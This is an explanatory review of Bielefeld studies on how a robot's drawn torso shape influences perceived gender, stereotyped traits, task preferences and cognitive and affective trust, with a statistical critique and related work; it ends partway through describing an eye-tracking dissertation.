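# Robot body shape, perceived gender and trust: the studies of Jasmin Bernotat and Friederike Eyssel

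## Before 2017: how robots came to be seen as male or female

In human–robot interaction research, gendering a robot means giving it features that people associate with men or women, such as a name, voice or hairstyle. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, a review of such experiments, Perugia and Lisy (2023) divide the process into two steps. Designers build cues into the robot, deliberately or not, and users then attribute a gender to it. Jasmin Bernotat, Friederike Eyssel and Janik Sachse studied the outline of the torso, a cue that earlier researchers had rarely studied. They wanted to know whether broad shoulders and a straight waist make a robot look male, and narrow shoulders and a narrow waist make it look female. They also wanted to know whether people then expect different traits from the two robots, give them different work and trust them differently.

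Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse worked at Bielefeld University in Germany. Its Cluster of Excellence Cognitive Interaction Technology (CITEC) is a publicly funded institute for robotics and cognition. Eyssel is a social psychologist who had been studying gender stereotypes about robots for several years. The university's publication database lists studies by Bernotat on how newcomers deal with a smart apartment and its service robot, as well as a 2021 dissertation on gender stereotypes and language processing. Sachse co-wrote both body-shape papers: a 2017 conference paper and a larger journal article published online in 2019 and in print in 2021.

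### A robot head with two hairstyles

Eyssel had first tested the idea on a robot's face. For *(S)he's Got the Look* (2012), she and Frank Hegel, also at Bielefeld, showed 60 students (30 men and 30 women, with a mean age of 24) pictures of Flobi, a robot head from CITEC with emotional facial expressions. The female version had long hair and slightly curved lips, while the male version had short hair and straighter, less defined lips.

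Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, a press report on the experiment, describes the procedure. Eyssel and Hegel presented the task as an evaluation of future technologies. The students rated how far the robot embodied each of 24 traits. Twelve were agency traits, the self-assertive qualities that people stereotypically expect of men, such as "assertive" and "dominant". The other twelve were communion traits, the friendly and caring qualities that people stereotypically expect of women, such as "polite" and "affectionate". The students then rated how likely they would be to use the robot for various stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. Perugia and Lisy record that the students also rated the robot on a 7-point scale from "rather male" to "rather female".

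The students judged the short-haired head more agentic and the long-haired head more communal. They thought the short-haired robot was better suited to repairing technical devices and guarding a house, and the long-haired one to household chores and looking after children and elderly people. Eyssel and Hegel saw two uses for the result. Designers could build robots that contradict the stereotypes, in the hope of weakening them, or robots that match users' expectations, so that people and robots work together more smoothly.

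The hair and the lips changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them affected the students' ratings, although later summaries tend to credit the hair. Pacific Standard reported that the students looked at both heads. If each student saw both, many could have guessed the experiment's purpose from two nearly identical pictures. Their ratings would then partly reflect knowledge of the stereotype, not only an impression of the robot.

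Other researchers used voices, names and colours to make robots seem male or female. *Keep an Eye on the Task!* (Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2005 experiment by Powers and colleagues in which a robot with either a male voice and grey lips or a female voice and pink lips talked with people about dating. People explained less about dating norms to the female version, as if they assumed it already knew about them.

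Kuchenbrandt's team, which included Eyssel, got a different result for robot gender. They had 73 people sort items on a touch-screen table under the instructions of NAO, a small humanoid robot. For some participants the robot was called Nero and had a low voice, and for others it was called Nera and had a higher one. Some sorted tools into a toolbox, while others sorted sewing equipment into a sewing box. Those who sorted sewing equipment made more errors, were less willing to accept the robot's help in a future task, and saw it as less humanlike. This was true with both Nero and Nera, so the gender typing of the task affected how people behaved, but the robot's gender did not. These participants had worked with a robot for about ten minutes, whereas the students in the Flobi experiment had only seen pictures of one.

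### The Meka M1: a humanlike body without a face

Many service robots have no face to which a designer could add lips or hair. One example is the Mobile Manipulator M1 from Meka Robotics, which CITEC acquired for its smart-apartment project. Bielefeld University's *The Caring Apartment* describes it as a torso on a moving base, with hands that imitate human ones. Its sensor head has camera eyes that register colour and depth, but the head cannot show facial expressions and has no lips or hairstyle to vary. Its torso does have shoulders and two arms.

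The M1 could be given a face because its head is interchangeable. In June 2016 CITEC presented the robot with a new expressive head, under the name Floka. Bielefeld University's *Service Robot Floka’s Big Debut* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Sven Wachsmuth as saying that his group could make a feminine version look more masculine. About a week later Floka competed at the RoboCup robotics championship with a sensor head again, according to the university's *CITEC Robot Floka Makes First Appearance at RoboCup World Championship* (2016). The body-shape question therefore concerned the robot with its plainer head, and other machines with humanlike bodies and technical heads. Both body-shape papers used pictures of the M1.

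Researchers had almost completely neglected the torso. Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers from 2005 to 2021 in which experimenters gave the same robot different genders. Twenty-eight studies used the voice as a cue, sixteen used a name and six used facial features. Only the two papers by Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse varied body proportions. The review excludes experiments that compared two different models of robot, where body shape may have varied along with other features.

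### What people read from a human torso

The waist-to-hip ratio (WHR) is waist size divided by hip size, so a lower value means a narrower waist relative to the hips. *Motion and Gender-Typing Features Interact in the Perception of Human Bodies* explains that after puberty women store more fat on the hips than men do, and the ratio becomes a useful sign of sex. Men also tend to have broader shoulders relative to their hips than women do. The Bielefeld papers measure shoulder width (SW) more simply, as a percentage of the male-shaped robot's shoulder width.

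Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse could take the idea that an outline is enough to suggest a sex from Richard Lippa's early study, *Sex Typing and the Perception of Body Outlines* (1983). Kerri Johnson and Louis Tassinary later separated the body's shape from its movement. In *Perceiving Sex Directly and Indirectly* (2005), they showed people animated walkers that differed in waist-to-hip ratio and in gait, from swaggering shoulders to swaying hips. Viewers looked mainly at the waist and hips. When Johnson and Tassinary told them the walker's sex beforehand, they looked there less, which suggests that they had been using that region to judge sex. Viewers also used gait to tell men from women, but indirectly, by judging whether the walk was masculine or feminine and inferring the sex from that.

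In *Swagger, Sway, and Sexuality*, Johnson, Gill and colleagues (2007) used the same kind of walkers and reported how viewers sorted each shape. The viewers were 95 New York University students, 79 of them women.

| WHR of the walker | Majority judgement | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | female | 94.7% |
| 0.6 | female | 87.2% |
| 0.7 | male | 58.9% |
| 0.8 | male | 92.0% |
| 0.9 | male | 94.7% |

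The Bielefeld team later gave its two robots the ratios at the ends of this range, 0.5 and 0.9. A ratio of 0.5 means hips twice the size of the waist, an exaggerated hourglass compared with real bodies. Judgements change from female to male somewhere just below 0.7. Chen, Nakamura and Watanabe (2023), in *Red biases sex categorization of human bodies*, found nearly the same boundary with Japanese students, who saw each silhouette for half a second. Their judgements switched at 0.66 for grey bodies and 0.69 for red ones. Colour moved the boundary slightly, but shape still decided most cases.

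Johnson and colleagues also compared the effects of body shape and gait on a common scale. For the choice between male and female, the coefficient was 1.78 for waist-to-hip ratio and 0.19 for gait. For ratings of masculinity and femininity, gait had the larger coefficient, 0.09 against 0.04. A still picture of a robot's torso might therefore lead people to call it male or female without making it seem especially masculine or feminine in manner. It is unclear which of these impressions triggers stereotypes about character. The students also had to choose "male" or "female" for every walker. People can reasonably see a robot as neither, so the percentages for human figures do not automatically apply to robots.

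### From stereotypes to two kinds of trust

*Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (2021) traces reactions to gendered robots back to first impressions. People use appearance to place what they see in a social category, then apply that category's stereotypes. For gender, these are largely the stereotypes of agency and communion that Eyssel and Hegel measured. Agency overlaps with competence, the ability to get things done, and communion overlaps with warmth, or whether someone means well.

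Trust divides in a similar way into two kinds, cognitive and affective. Cognitive trust is confidence that a robot will perform competently, reliably and predictably. Someone who has it might agree with the statement "I could rely on this robot to do the job properly". Affective trust is confidence in the robot's motives and goodwill, as in "I feel that this robot would treat me with care". (Both statements are illustrations, not items from the Bielefeld questionnaires.) A person can have one kind of trust without the other. For example, someone may trust a robot to carry a heavy box across a room and still not want it near a frightened child.

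If people apply gender stereotypes to robots, they should place more cognitive trust in a male-looking robot, because they credit men with agency, which suggests competence. They should place more affective trust in a female-looking robot, because they credit women with communion, which suggests good intentions. They should also prefer the male-looking robot for tasks such as transporting goods and the female-looking one for tasks such as caring for children. Kuchenbrandt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Clifford Nass and his collaborators found a similar pattern with computers. People found a tutoring computer more informative about technology when it had a male voice, and more informative about relationships when it had a female voice.

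The prediction about trust can fail at several steps. People may see a robot as female but not as warm, or see it as warm but not trust its motives, perhaps because they do not believe that a machine has any. So it helps to measure perceived gender, traits, task preferences and trust separately, as Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse did.

Participants' own gender may also affect how they judge a robot, though the evidence before 2017 was inconsistent. Siegel and colleagues found in 2009 that people rated a robot of the opposite gender more favourably, while Eyssel and colleagues found in 2012 that people preferred a robot of their own gender and felt closer to it.

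### How to read the results

In both body-shape studies, participants rated how male and how female the robot looked on two 7-point scales. The Flobi experiment had used a single scale from male to female. On a single scale, a robot that looks like neither sex gets the same midpoint score as one that looks like a mixture of both. With two scales, the robot that looks like neither would score low on both, and the mixed one would score high on both.

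These ratings serve as the manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived the difference the experimenters built in. If participants did not perceive it, researchers could not conclude anything about gender stereotypes from a missing effect on trust. Thirteen of the 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review had no such check, although cues sometimes fail. In a 2016 experiment by Paetzel and colleagues, for example, participants' ratings of perceived gender did not differ significantly between a male face and a neutral one.

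A p value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if body shape had no effect. Psychologists by convention call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and many call values between 0.05 and 0.10 a tendency, which is weak evidence. If a researcher tests twenty outcomes and body shape affects none of them, about one will still come out significant on average.

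Because p depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the difference, researchers also report effect sizes. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter. If one robot scores 4.5, the other scores 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A small difference can still give a large d. Chen and colleagues found a shift from 0.66 to 0.69 for red bodies, which gives a d of 0.79 because their participants shifted so consistently.

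Partial eta squared expresses an effect as a share of variation. It is the variation that the factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that remains unexplained:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for "sum of squares", a measure of variation. An effect counts as small if the share of variation it explains is about 0.01, medium if it is about 0.06 and large if it is about 0.14. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to roughly 0.06. Small studies easily miss effects of that size. Kuchenbrandt and colleagues calculated that with 73 participants they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it explained roughly a tenth of the variation or more. They found no influence of robot gender, but they could have missed a modest one. The same caution applies to the body-shape studies, which had 83 and 107 participants.

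A covariate is a characteristic of the participants that the analysis adjusts for, such as technology commitment, a person's general readiness to use new technology. People who like technology may trust any robot more, so if more of them happen to rate the female-shaped robot than the male-shaped one, it will look more trustworthy than it is. The adjustment estimates how strongly technology commitment predicts trust and removes the predicted differences before comparing the robots. It can also make a real difference easier to detect by reducing unexplained variation. But the result can depend on which covariates the researchers include, particularly in a small sample, so an effect that appears only after adjustment is less certain than one that appears with and without it.

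## The 2017 experiment: one robot drawn with two torsos

In *Shape it*, Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2017) compared two drawings of the Meka M1 robot with differently shaped torsos. Participants in an online survey each saw one drawing. They rated how male and how female the robot looked, what character it seemed to have, which tasks would suit it and how much they would trust it. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Social Robotics, held in Tsukuba, Japan, in November 2017.

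### The two drawings

The male-shaped robot had a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.9. The female-shaped robot had a ratio of 0.5, and its shoulders were 80% as wide as the male-shaped robot's. If both had hips measuring 50 centimetres, the male-shaped robot's waist would measure 45 centimetres and the female-shaped robot's 25.

The male-shaped robot is much closer to a real human body than the female-shaped one. Trovato, Lucho and Paredes (2018), in *She's Electric*, cite measured ratios of 0.90 to 1.10 for men and 0.70 to 0.90 for women. Their closest human example to the female-shaped robot is a nineteenth-century woman in a corset, at 0.50, and the Bratz fashion doll is at 0.52. They estimate similar ratios for two real robots, about 0.5 for IOmi, a guidance robot with a skirt-shaped base, and about 0.45 for Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. The female shape in the experiment is therefore a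 strong cue, and a more lifelike waist might have less effect.

### The survey and its predictions

After a pilot with 60 people, Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse surveyed 83 others: 55 women, 26 men and two people who did not state their gender. Their mean age was 26. Each person saw only one robot, so nobody could work out what the researchers were testing by comparing the two torsos.

The researchers predicted that the male-shaped robot would score higher on perceived maleness (H1), agency (H2), suitability for male tasks (H3) and cognitive trust (H4). They predicted that the female-shaped robot would score higher on perceived femaleness (H1), communion (H2), suitability for female tasks (H3) and affective trust (H4).

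Participants answered the two questions about the robot's gender before those about traits, tasks and trust. The gender scales ran from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researchers based the trait questions on a German version of the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, a list of characteristics that people stereotype as masculine or feminine.

The researchers also measured characteristics of the participants to use as covariates, including technology commitment, ambivalent sexism (both hostile and patronising attitudes to women) and the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Another covariate was social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. This matters because someone who wants to appear unprejudiced may avoid giving the "female" robot the childcare job, whatever their first impression.

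### What the participants answered

The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating | Male-shaped robot | Female-shaped robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How male it looks | 4.91 | 2.29 | significant, as predicted |
| How female it looks | 2.68 | 5.42 | significant, as predicted |
| Agency | 3.53 | 3.51 | no difference |
| Communion | 3.45 | 4.00 | tendency, as predicted (p = 0.062) |
| Suited to male tasks | 5.09 | 4.70 | not significant |
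| Suited to female tasks | 2.59 | 3.79 | significant, as predicted |
| Cognitive trust | 4.12 | 4.30 | significant after adjustment, against the prediction |
| Affective trust | 3.10 | 3.75 | significant, as predicted |

The torso alone led people to see the robot as male or female. The two drawings differed by more than two and a half points on each gender scale, a large gap for this kind of research. Perugia and Lisy describe an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues in which a robot with a male face scored 5.50 for perceived gender and one with a female face scored 6.07, a significant difference of only about half a point. Perugia and Lisy also found that people generally had more trouble categorising female robots than male ones. But in the 2017 drawings, the female-shaped robot looked more female (5.42) than the male-shaped robot looked male (4.91).

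Apart from perceived gender, the results supported the predictions about the female-shaped robot much better than those about the male-shaped one. People preferred the female-shaped robot for female tasks, placed more affective trust in it and tended to see it as more communal. The male-shaped robot did not score significantly higher on agency, male tasks or cognitive trust, though the researchers' abstract describes the difference in male tasks as a tendency.

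The robot's shape had a limited effect on which tasks participants thought suited it. On average, they rated the male-shaped robot's suitability at 5.09 for male tasks and 2.59 for female tasks, and the female-shaped robot's at 4.70 and 3.79. The female shape therefore reduced the preference for male tasks from 2.5 points to 0.9 without reversing it. Most of that change came from higher ratings for female tasks. People may think any robot is suited to transporting goods but doubt that any robot is suited to caring for children.

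Affective trust was below the scale's midpoint of 4 for both robots, at 3.75 for the female-shaped robot and lower for the male-shaped one. On average, participants did not trust either robot's goodwill, though they doubted the female-shaped robot's less. Cognitive trust was slightly above the midpoint for both.

### How large the differences were

The published means and standard deviations allow a rough calculation of Cohen's d, if the two groups were the same size:

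d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD, where SD = √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

The means for perceived maleness differ by 2.62 (4.91 − 2.29). The combined standard deviation is roughly 1.4, so d is about 1.9.

The next table gives the same calculation for other ratings. It also expresses each difference as the chance that a randomly picked person from the group with the higher average gave their robot a higher rating than a randomly picked person from the other group gave theirs. A result of 50% would mean no difference. These percentages assume that the ratings follow a bell curve.

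| Rating | Robot with the higher average | Approximate d | Share of comparisons it would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| How male it looks | male-shaped | 1.9 | 91% |
| Suited to female tasks | female-shaped | 0.9 | 74% |
| Affective trust | female-shaped | 0.7 | 69% |
| Cognitive trust | female-shaped | 0.2 | 56% |

The effects on female tasks and affective trust are unlikely to be due to chance. Without covariates, p would be about 0.0001 for female tasks and about 0.002 for affective trust. The researchers tested six outcomes besides perceived gender, which raises the risk of a false positive, but both results remain significant under a strict correction that divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, to 0.008. The size of the effect on affective trust remains uncertain. With 83 participants, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.3 (fairly small) to 1.1 (very large).

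The same uncertainty applies to agency, where the averages were almost identical. The data make a difference of half a standard deviation unlikely, but body shape could still have an effect too small for this survey to detect.

### The unexpected result for cognitive trust

The difference in cognitive trust is much less certain. The paper reports the test as F(1,70) = 4.22, p = 0.44. F compares the variation between the groups with the unexplained variation within them, and the numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data the test uses. An F of 4.22 with these degrees of freedom gives a p of 0.044, so the printed value must be missing a zero. A p of 0.44 would require an F of about 0.6.

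The misprint makes a significant result look like chance. Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse also write in the abstract that perceiving the robot as male did not affect cognitive trust, but Perugia and Lisy count the result as showing that the female robot elicited more of it.

The unadjusted ratings do not show a significant difference. For two equal groups, the test statistic t can be calculated from d and the total number of participants, N:

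t = d × √N / 2

With 83 participants and a d slightly above 0.2, t is about 1 and p is about 0.3. A difference would need a d of about 0.44 to be significant in a sample this size. The significant result therefore depends on the adjustment for covariates.

Adjusting for the covariates made a surprisingly large difference. An F of 4.22 with 70 degrees of freedom corresponds to a partial eta squared of 4.22 / (4.22 + 70), or about 0.057, which is close to a medium effect. The unadjusted difference corresponds to about 0.01. If the covariates had only reduced the unexplained variation, they would have had to account for about three quarters of the variation in cognitive trust, which is implausible for questionnaires about general attitudes. A covariate that correlates with trust at 0.4, for example, explains only 16% of the variation.

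The adjustment probably also widened the gap between the two averages, which could happen if the people who saw the male-shaped robot already happened to trust technology more. Missing answers may have contributed too. The test had 70 degrees of freedom, while a simple comparison of two groups with 83 participants in total has 81. Covariates, other terms in the analysis or participants with incomplete answers must account for the difference of eleven.

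Psychologists disagree about how suspicious to be of such results. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can get a false positive by adding a covariate. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they got the impossible result that hearing the Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). They recommend that researchers who use a covariate also report the result without it.

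Wang, Sparks and colleagues (2017), in *Using independent covariates in experimental designs*, defend the practice within limits. In their simulations, a researcher who tried the analysis both with and without a single covariate had a false-positive rate below 8%, compared with the usual 5%. In an experiment with 80 participants, about the size of the body-shape survey, one good covariate could increase the chance of detecting a real effect as much as adding 26 participants would. But Wang and colleagues advise against trying several covariates until a result becomes significant, and consider it best to choose the covariate in advance. Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse state that they report all data exclusions, manipulations and measures, which rules out one way of hiding unfavourable results but does not show whether they chose the covariates before seeing the data.

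The timing of the covariate questions also matters. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against adjusting for anything the experiment could have changed. Someone who has just considered whether a robot with an hourglass figure should look after children might answer questions about sexism differently. But asking those questions first can prime people to react differently to what follows, as *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2025) explains. Questions about sexism might, for instance, make participants notice the robot's figure.

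Overall, the 2017 data give no sign that people trust a male-shaped robot more to do its job well, and only weak evidence that they trust it less. The lower trust is less likely to be a quirk of one sample because *The (fe)male robot* (Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse, 2019) again found more cognitive trust in the female-shaped robot.

### Stereotypes and other explanations

Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse conclude that a robot's body shape activates gender stereotypes, which strongly affect people's attitudes and trust. They suggest that the male shape had so little effect because people think of robots as male by default, so a male torso would add no new information.

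This explains only part of the pattern. Participants gave the female-shaped robot only 2.29 for maleness, so its shape overrode any such default. If they had judged agency by perceived gender, they should have rated this robot as less agentic than the male-shaped one, but the two scores were practically equal. Perhaps people credit robots with some agency because they are machines, whatever their apparent gender.

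The link between stereotypes and trust is also uncertain. The researchers expected people to see the female-shaped robot as more communal and therefore to trust its intentions more, but the evidence for a difference in perceived communion (p = 0.062) is weaker than that for a difference in affective trust. Perceived communion may still partly explain the difference in trust, but something else about the drawings could have affected trust directly.

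One possible explanation is size. The female-shaped robot had both a narrower waist and narrower shoulders, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It may also have looked slighter and less able to hurt anyone, which could make it seem better suited to looking after a child even to people who did not think of it as female. Trovato and his co-authors avoided this problem in their own drawings by keeping the shoulder design constant, because shoulder width might distort the results, and by adjusting each figure's overall volume so that none looked fatter or slimmer than the others.

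The survey also had no neutral torso for comparison, so the difference in affective trust could mean that the female shape made people more trusting, that the male shape made them less trusting, or both. A neutral torso would also have tested the idea of a male default, because if people see robots as male by default, they should respond to it much as they do to the male-shaped robot. The survey used only one drawing of each type, so some accidental detail of either picture could have influenced the ratings.

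The order of the questions may have strengthened the effects. Participants were asked how male and how female the robot looked just before they judged its character and suitability for various jobs, which drew their attention to gender. Some may then have applied stereotypes that would not otherwise have occurred to them, while others may have noticed the purpose of the survey and resisted. The agency ratings suggest that participants were not simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because they did not rate the male-shaped robot as more assertive. Asking half the participants about gender at the end would have shown how much the order mattered.

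The participants' own gender is another possible explanation. Two thirds of them were women, and some earlier research had found that people feel closer to a robot of their own gender. That could raise trust in the female-shaped robot even if stereotypes about women being caring played no part. The survey included only 26 men, or about 13 for each robot if they were evenly split, which is too few to check whether men responded differently.

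Finally, participants tended to see the male-shaped robot as more machinelike (p = 0.063). This difference is about as well supported as the difference in communion, and it could explain much of the same pattern. People may doubt that a more machinelike robot is friendly or means well, and they may not want it to care for children. They would have no reason to think it less capable of carrying boxes, so their ratings of agency and male tasks would hardly change. Adjusting for how machinelike each robot looked would not settle the matter, because the drawings influenced that impression, which is the problem Montgomery and his co-authors describe. A better test would use male-shaped and female-shaped robots that people find equally machinelike.

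## 2017 to 2021: the replication and related studies

For *The (fe)male robot*, Bernotat and colleagues repeated their survey with 107 new participants (63 women, 43 men and one person who did not state a gender). Their mean age was 27. Perugia and Lisy classify the study as a replication. Participants again saw one picture of the Meka M1, with the same waist-to-hip ratios and shoulder widths as in 2017, and rated how male and how female it looked on the same two scales.

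### The two surveys compared

| Outcome | 2017 (83 participants) | Replication (107 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | followed body shape | followed body shape |
| Communion | tendency in favour of the female shape | significantly higher for the female shape |
| Agency | no difference | no difference |
| Female tasks | female shape preferred | female shape preferred |
| Male tasks | no significant difference | no difference |
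| Affective trust | higher for the female shape | higher for the female shape |
| Cognitive trust | higher for the female shape, but only after adjustment | higher for the female shape |

Communion is the only outcome that clearly changed, and the larger sample alone may explain this, even if the effect was no bigger. In a simple comparison of two groups of equal size, the 2017 p value of 0.062 corresponds to a d of about 0.42. The same d in a sample of 107 gives a p of about 0.03.

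The result still matters because communion was the weakest part of the argument linking stereotypes to affective trust. The two robots now differed significantly on both communion and affective trust in the same survey, though that does not show that one difference caused the other.

Two surveys that found no difference in agency or male tasks are better evidence than one, but they cannot rule out a small effect. Surveys of these sizes would both miss a true effect of body shape on agency about one time in ten if it were half a standard deviation, and about seven times in ten if it were 0.2 standard deviations.

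The evidence that people place more cognitive trust in the female-shaped robot looks stronger than it did after 2017. If body shape made no difference, a second significant result in the same direction would occur about one time in forty, provided the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. The strength of the evidence depends largely on whether the difference holds without covariates, which it did not in the first survey.

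Accounts differ on whether the team expected the female-shaped robot's advantage. In 2017 the team predicted more cognitive trust in the male-shaped robot. In the abstract of the replication, Bernotat and colleagues list the female-shaped robot's advantage among the results they had hypothesised, but Perugia and Lisy describe it as contrary to the researchers' assumptions in both studies. If the team revised its prediction after the first survey, the replication directly tested the earlier unexpected result. If the team kept its original prediction, the results of both studies contradicted that prediction.

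In either case, the original reasoning about cognitive trust needs revising. Participants in neither survey credited the male-shaped robot with more agency, which was supposed to lead them to trust it more. A dominant robot is also not obviously a dependable one. People who found the female-shaped robot friendlier may also have thought better of it in general, including how well it would do its job, which psychologists call a halo effect.

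### What a replication by the same team can rule out

The second survey makes it unlikely that the main results were accidents of one sample. It does much less to rule out explanations that would apply equally to both surveys, such as the female-shaped robot's slighter build or the male-shaped robot's more machinelike look. The same researchers also chose the questions and covariates for both surveys.

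Perugia and Lisy recommend replications that keep a design but change one part of it, such as the robot or the gender cue. They count both body-shape studies as such replications, because Bernotat and her co-authors used the method of Eyssel and Hegel's Flobi experiment but varied the torso instead of the hair and lips. The new cue reproduced the earlier results for communion and female tasks, but not those for agency and male tasks, which had favoured the short-haired head.

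The cue may be responsible, but the way participants saw the robots may be too. According to Perugia and Lisy's table of designs, each student in the Flobi experiment rated both heads, whereas each participant in the body-shape surveys rated a single torso. People who see two versions can compare them, so a slight difference in apparent assertiveness shows up in the ratings, while someone who sees only one has to judge it against robots in general or whatever else comes to mind.

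### The participants' own attitudes

Bernotat and colleagues report that several characteristics of the participants affected their impressions of the robots:

- the motivation to give socially desirable answers
- beliefs about which agentic and communal traits are appropriate for men and for women
- sexist attitudes
- the participant's own gender
- technology commitment

Such a characteristic may raise or lower the ratings of both robots equally, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, or it may change the gap. For example, if half the participants rate the female-shaped robot a full point higher for childcare and the other half rate the two robots the same, the average gap is half a point, although neither group has a gap of that size.

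Perugia and Lisy write that two of the characteristics, benevolent sexism and the tendency to give socially desirable answers, affected how far participants stereotyped the robots, which suggests the second kind of influence. They add that other studies have confirmed this. Benevolent sexism includes the belief that women are gentle and need men's protection. Its role makes sense because the female-shaped robot's advantages included communion and caring tasks.

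Social desirability is harder to interpret because participants who wanted to appear unprejudiced would rate the two robots more alike, while those who wanted to please the researchers would exaggerate the difference.

These findings about attitudes are less secure than the main results. Five characteristics and six outcomes make thirty possible relationships, enough for one or two to be statistically significant by chance. Comparing subgroups also requires far more participants. With 43 men and 63 women, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between men's and women's reactions to body shape only if it was about 1.1 standard deviations, which would be very large. It is therefore important that other researchers found similar effects of benevolent sexism and social desirability.

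Bernotat and colleagues warn of the risks of designing gendered robots and recommend that anyone who gives a robot a gender do so deliberately, with its effects on human–robot interaction in mind. A designer could easily gender a robot by accident. For example, if an engineer narrows a robot's midsection to save weight, people may consider it better suited to looking after children. The advice does not settle whether designers should follow the stereotypes or contradict them.

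### Separating the waist from the chest

While the Bielefeld surveys were under way, Eyssel and Bernotat also studied body shape with researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo and the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru. In *The Influence of Body Proportions on Perceived Gender of Robots*, Trovato, Lucho and colleagues (2018) reported an online survey in Latin America. They varied the robots' waist-to-hip and chest-to-hip ratios. Both ratios affected which gender people attributed to a robot and the extent to which they credited it with mental abilities (mind attribution).

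The result about minds suggests another way body shape could influence affective trust. Only something with a mind can have goodwill, so if people see more of a mind in a feminine-looking robot, they may find it easier to believe that it means well, whether or not they think of women as caring.

In *She's Electric*, Trovato, Lucho and Paredes extended the survey. A professional designer drew six versions of a plain robot, combining three chest-to-hip ratios (0.80, 1.00 and 1.20) with two waist-to-hip ratios (0.60 and 1.00). Each figure stood on a trunk with a square base, because legs might look masculine and a solid lower block might look like a skirt. Both ratios varied by 0.4 so that neither would stand out more than the other.

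The analysis covered 158 people: 56 Japanese, 27 other Asians, 54 Peruvians and 21 from other, mostly Western countries. Each saw all six drawings in random order, under names such as "ZX-A1". They first filled in "he" or "she" in a short text about the robot, then rated its masculine and feminine traits on a 5-point scale.

Participants could leave the gap blank, but the researchers did not offer "it" as an option because that was the obvious answer. In an earlier experiment, people who met the guidance robot IOmi had called it "it", although its designers meant it to be female. The survey therefore measured which gender people choose when they have to think of a robot as a person. Outside a survey, many people may not think of a robot as male or female.

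The next table compares the influence of the two ratios. A higher Wald statistic means stronger evidence that a factor predicts the choice of pronoun.

| Answer | Chest-to-hip ratio | Waist-to-hip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" (Wald statistic) | 25.8 | 78.9 |
| Masculine traits (partial η²) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Feminine traits (partial η²) | 0.05 | 0.04 |

All six effects were significant. Waist shape had more influence than chest shape on the pronoun participants chose, but less on their ratings of masculine traits. The pronouns and trait ratings did not always match. Participants mostly called some straight-waisted figures "he" but rated them relatively high on feminine traits. They gave masculine traits to a figure with a narrow waist and a masculine chest shape, yet about a third of them called it "she". Perceived gender and gender-typed traits are therefore partly separate judgements,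 which fits the Bielefeld finding that a robot can look clearly female without seeming any less agentic.

The effect on masculine traits was modest. The most masculine chest shape averaged 1.67 and the other two 1.34 and 1.30, which gives a d of about 0.4. There is about a one in four chance that both Bielefeld surveys would have missed an effect of that size. Participants saw every version and could compare them, as the students had with the two Flobi heads. Both experiments that allowed a comparison found a difference in agency, while the two surveys that showed each person a single robot did not. The opportunity to compare is a plausible reason for the conflicting results, but four studies that also differ in other ways are too few to prove it.

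The drawings separate only some of the cues that the Bielefeld team had changed together. A narrow waist affected perceived gender even when shoulder design and overall volume stayed the same, so the hourglass shape does not work merely by making a robot look smaller. The effect appeared at a ratio of 0.60, which is less extreme than 0.5. No drawing varied shoulder width alone. Trovato, Lucho and Paredes also did not ask about trust or tasks, so people may still have trusted the female-shaped M1 more because it looked slighter.

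Participants used "he" most of the time. Only the Peruvians and the Westerners as a group mostly chose "she", and only for two of the three narrow-waisted figures. Viewers in Johnson and colleagues' study had overwhelmingly judged human walkers with the same waist-to-hip ratio to be female. The difference supports the Bielefeld team's suggestion that people think of robots as male by default, and some participants said that the word "robot" was male to them. Grammar may have contributed in Spanish, where the introductory phrase "este robot" is masculine, but it cannot explain why Japanese participants used "he" for every figure.

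Trovato, Lucho and Paredes had expected culture to matter, but the difference between East and West in the choice of pronoun fell just short of significance (p = 0.058), and the trait ratings did not differ significantly. People who knew more about product design or robots gave slightly lower ratings for feminine traits (correlations of −0.24 and −0.19), but their ratings for masculine traits showed no such relationship. The researchers suggest that people familiar with robots see them more as machines, and that people familiar with design recognise the tricks designers use to suggest a gender.

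### Where people look when they hear a stereotype

Participants in all of these studies had time to consider their answers. In her dissertation, *Keep an eye on stereotypes*, Bernotat (2021) used eye tracking to study a faster reaction. In this kind of experiment, people listen to a sentence while looking at pictures, and a device tracks their gaze. Listeners tend to look at whatever they think the sentence is about, often before the speaker names it. If a word stereotypically suggests a woman, they might look at a female character before they know whom the sentence describes.

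Bernotat ran four experiments. The stereotype was in the adverb in Experiments 1 and 3 and in the main verb in Experiments 2 and 4. In Experiments 3 and 4, the possible targets were robots. She also tested whether a male speaker's voice would strengthen the effect, and whether the effect depended on participants' sexism, beliefs about gender roles, motivation to control sexist responses and social desirability.

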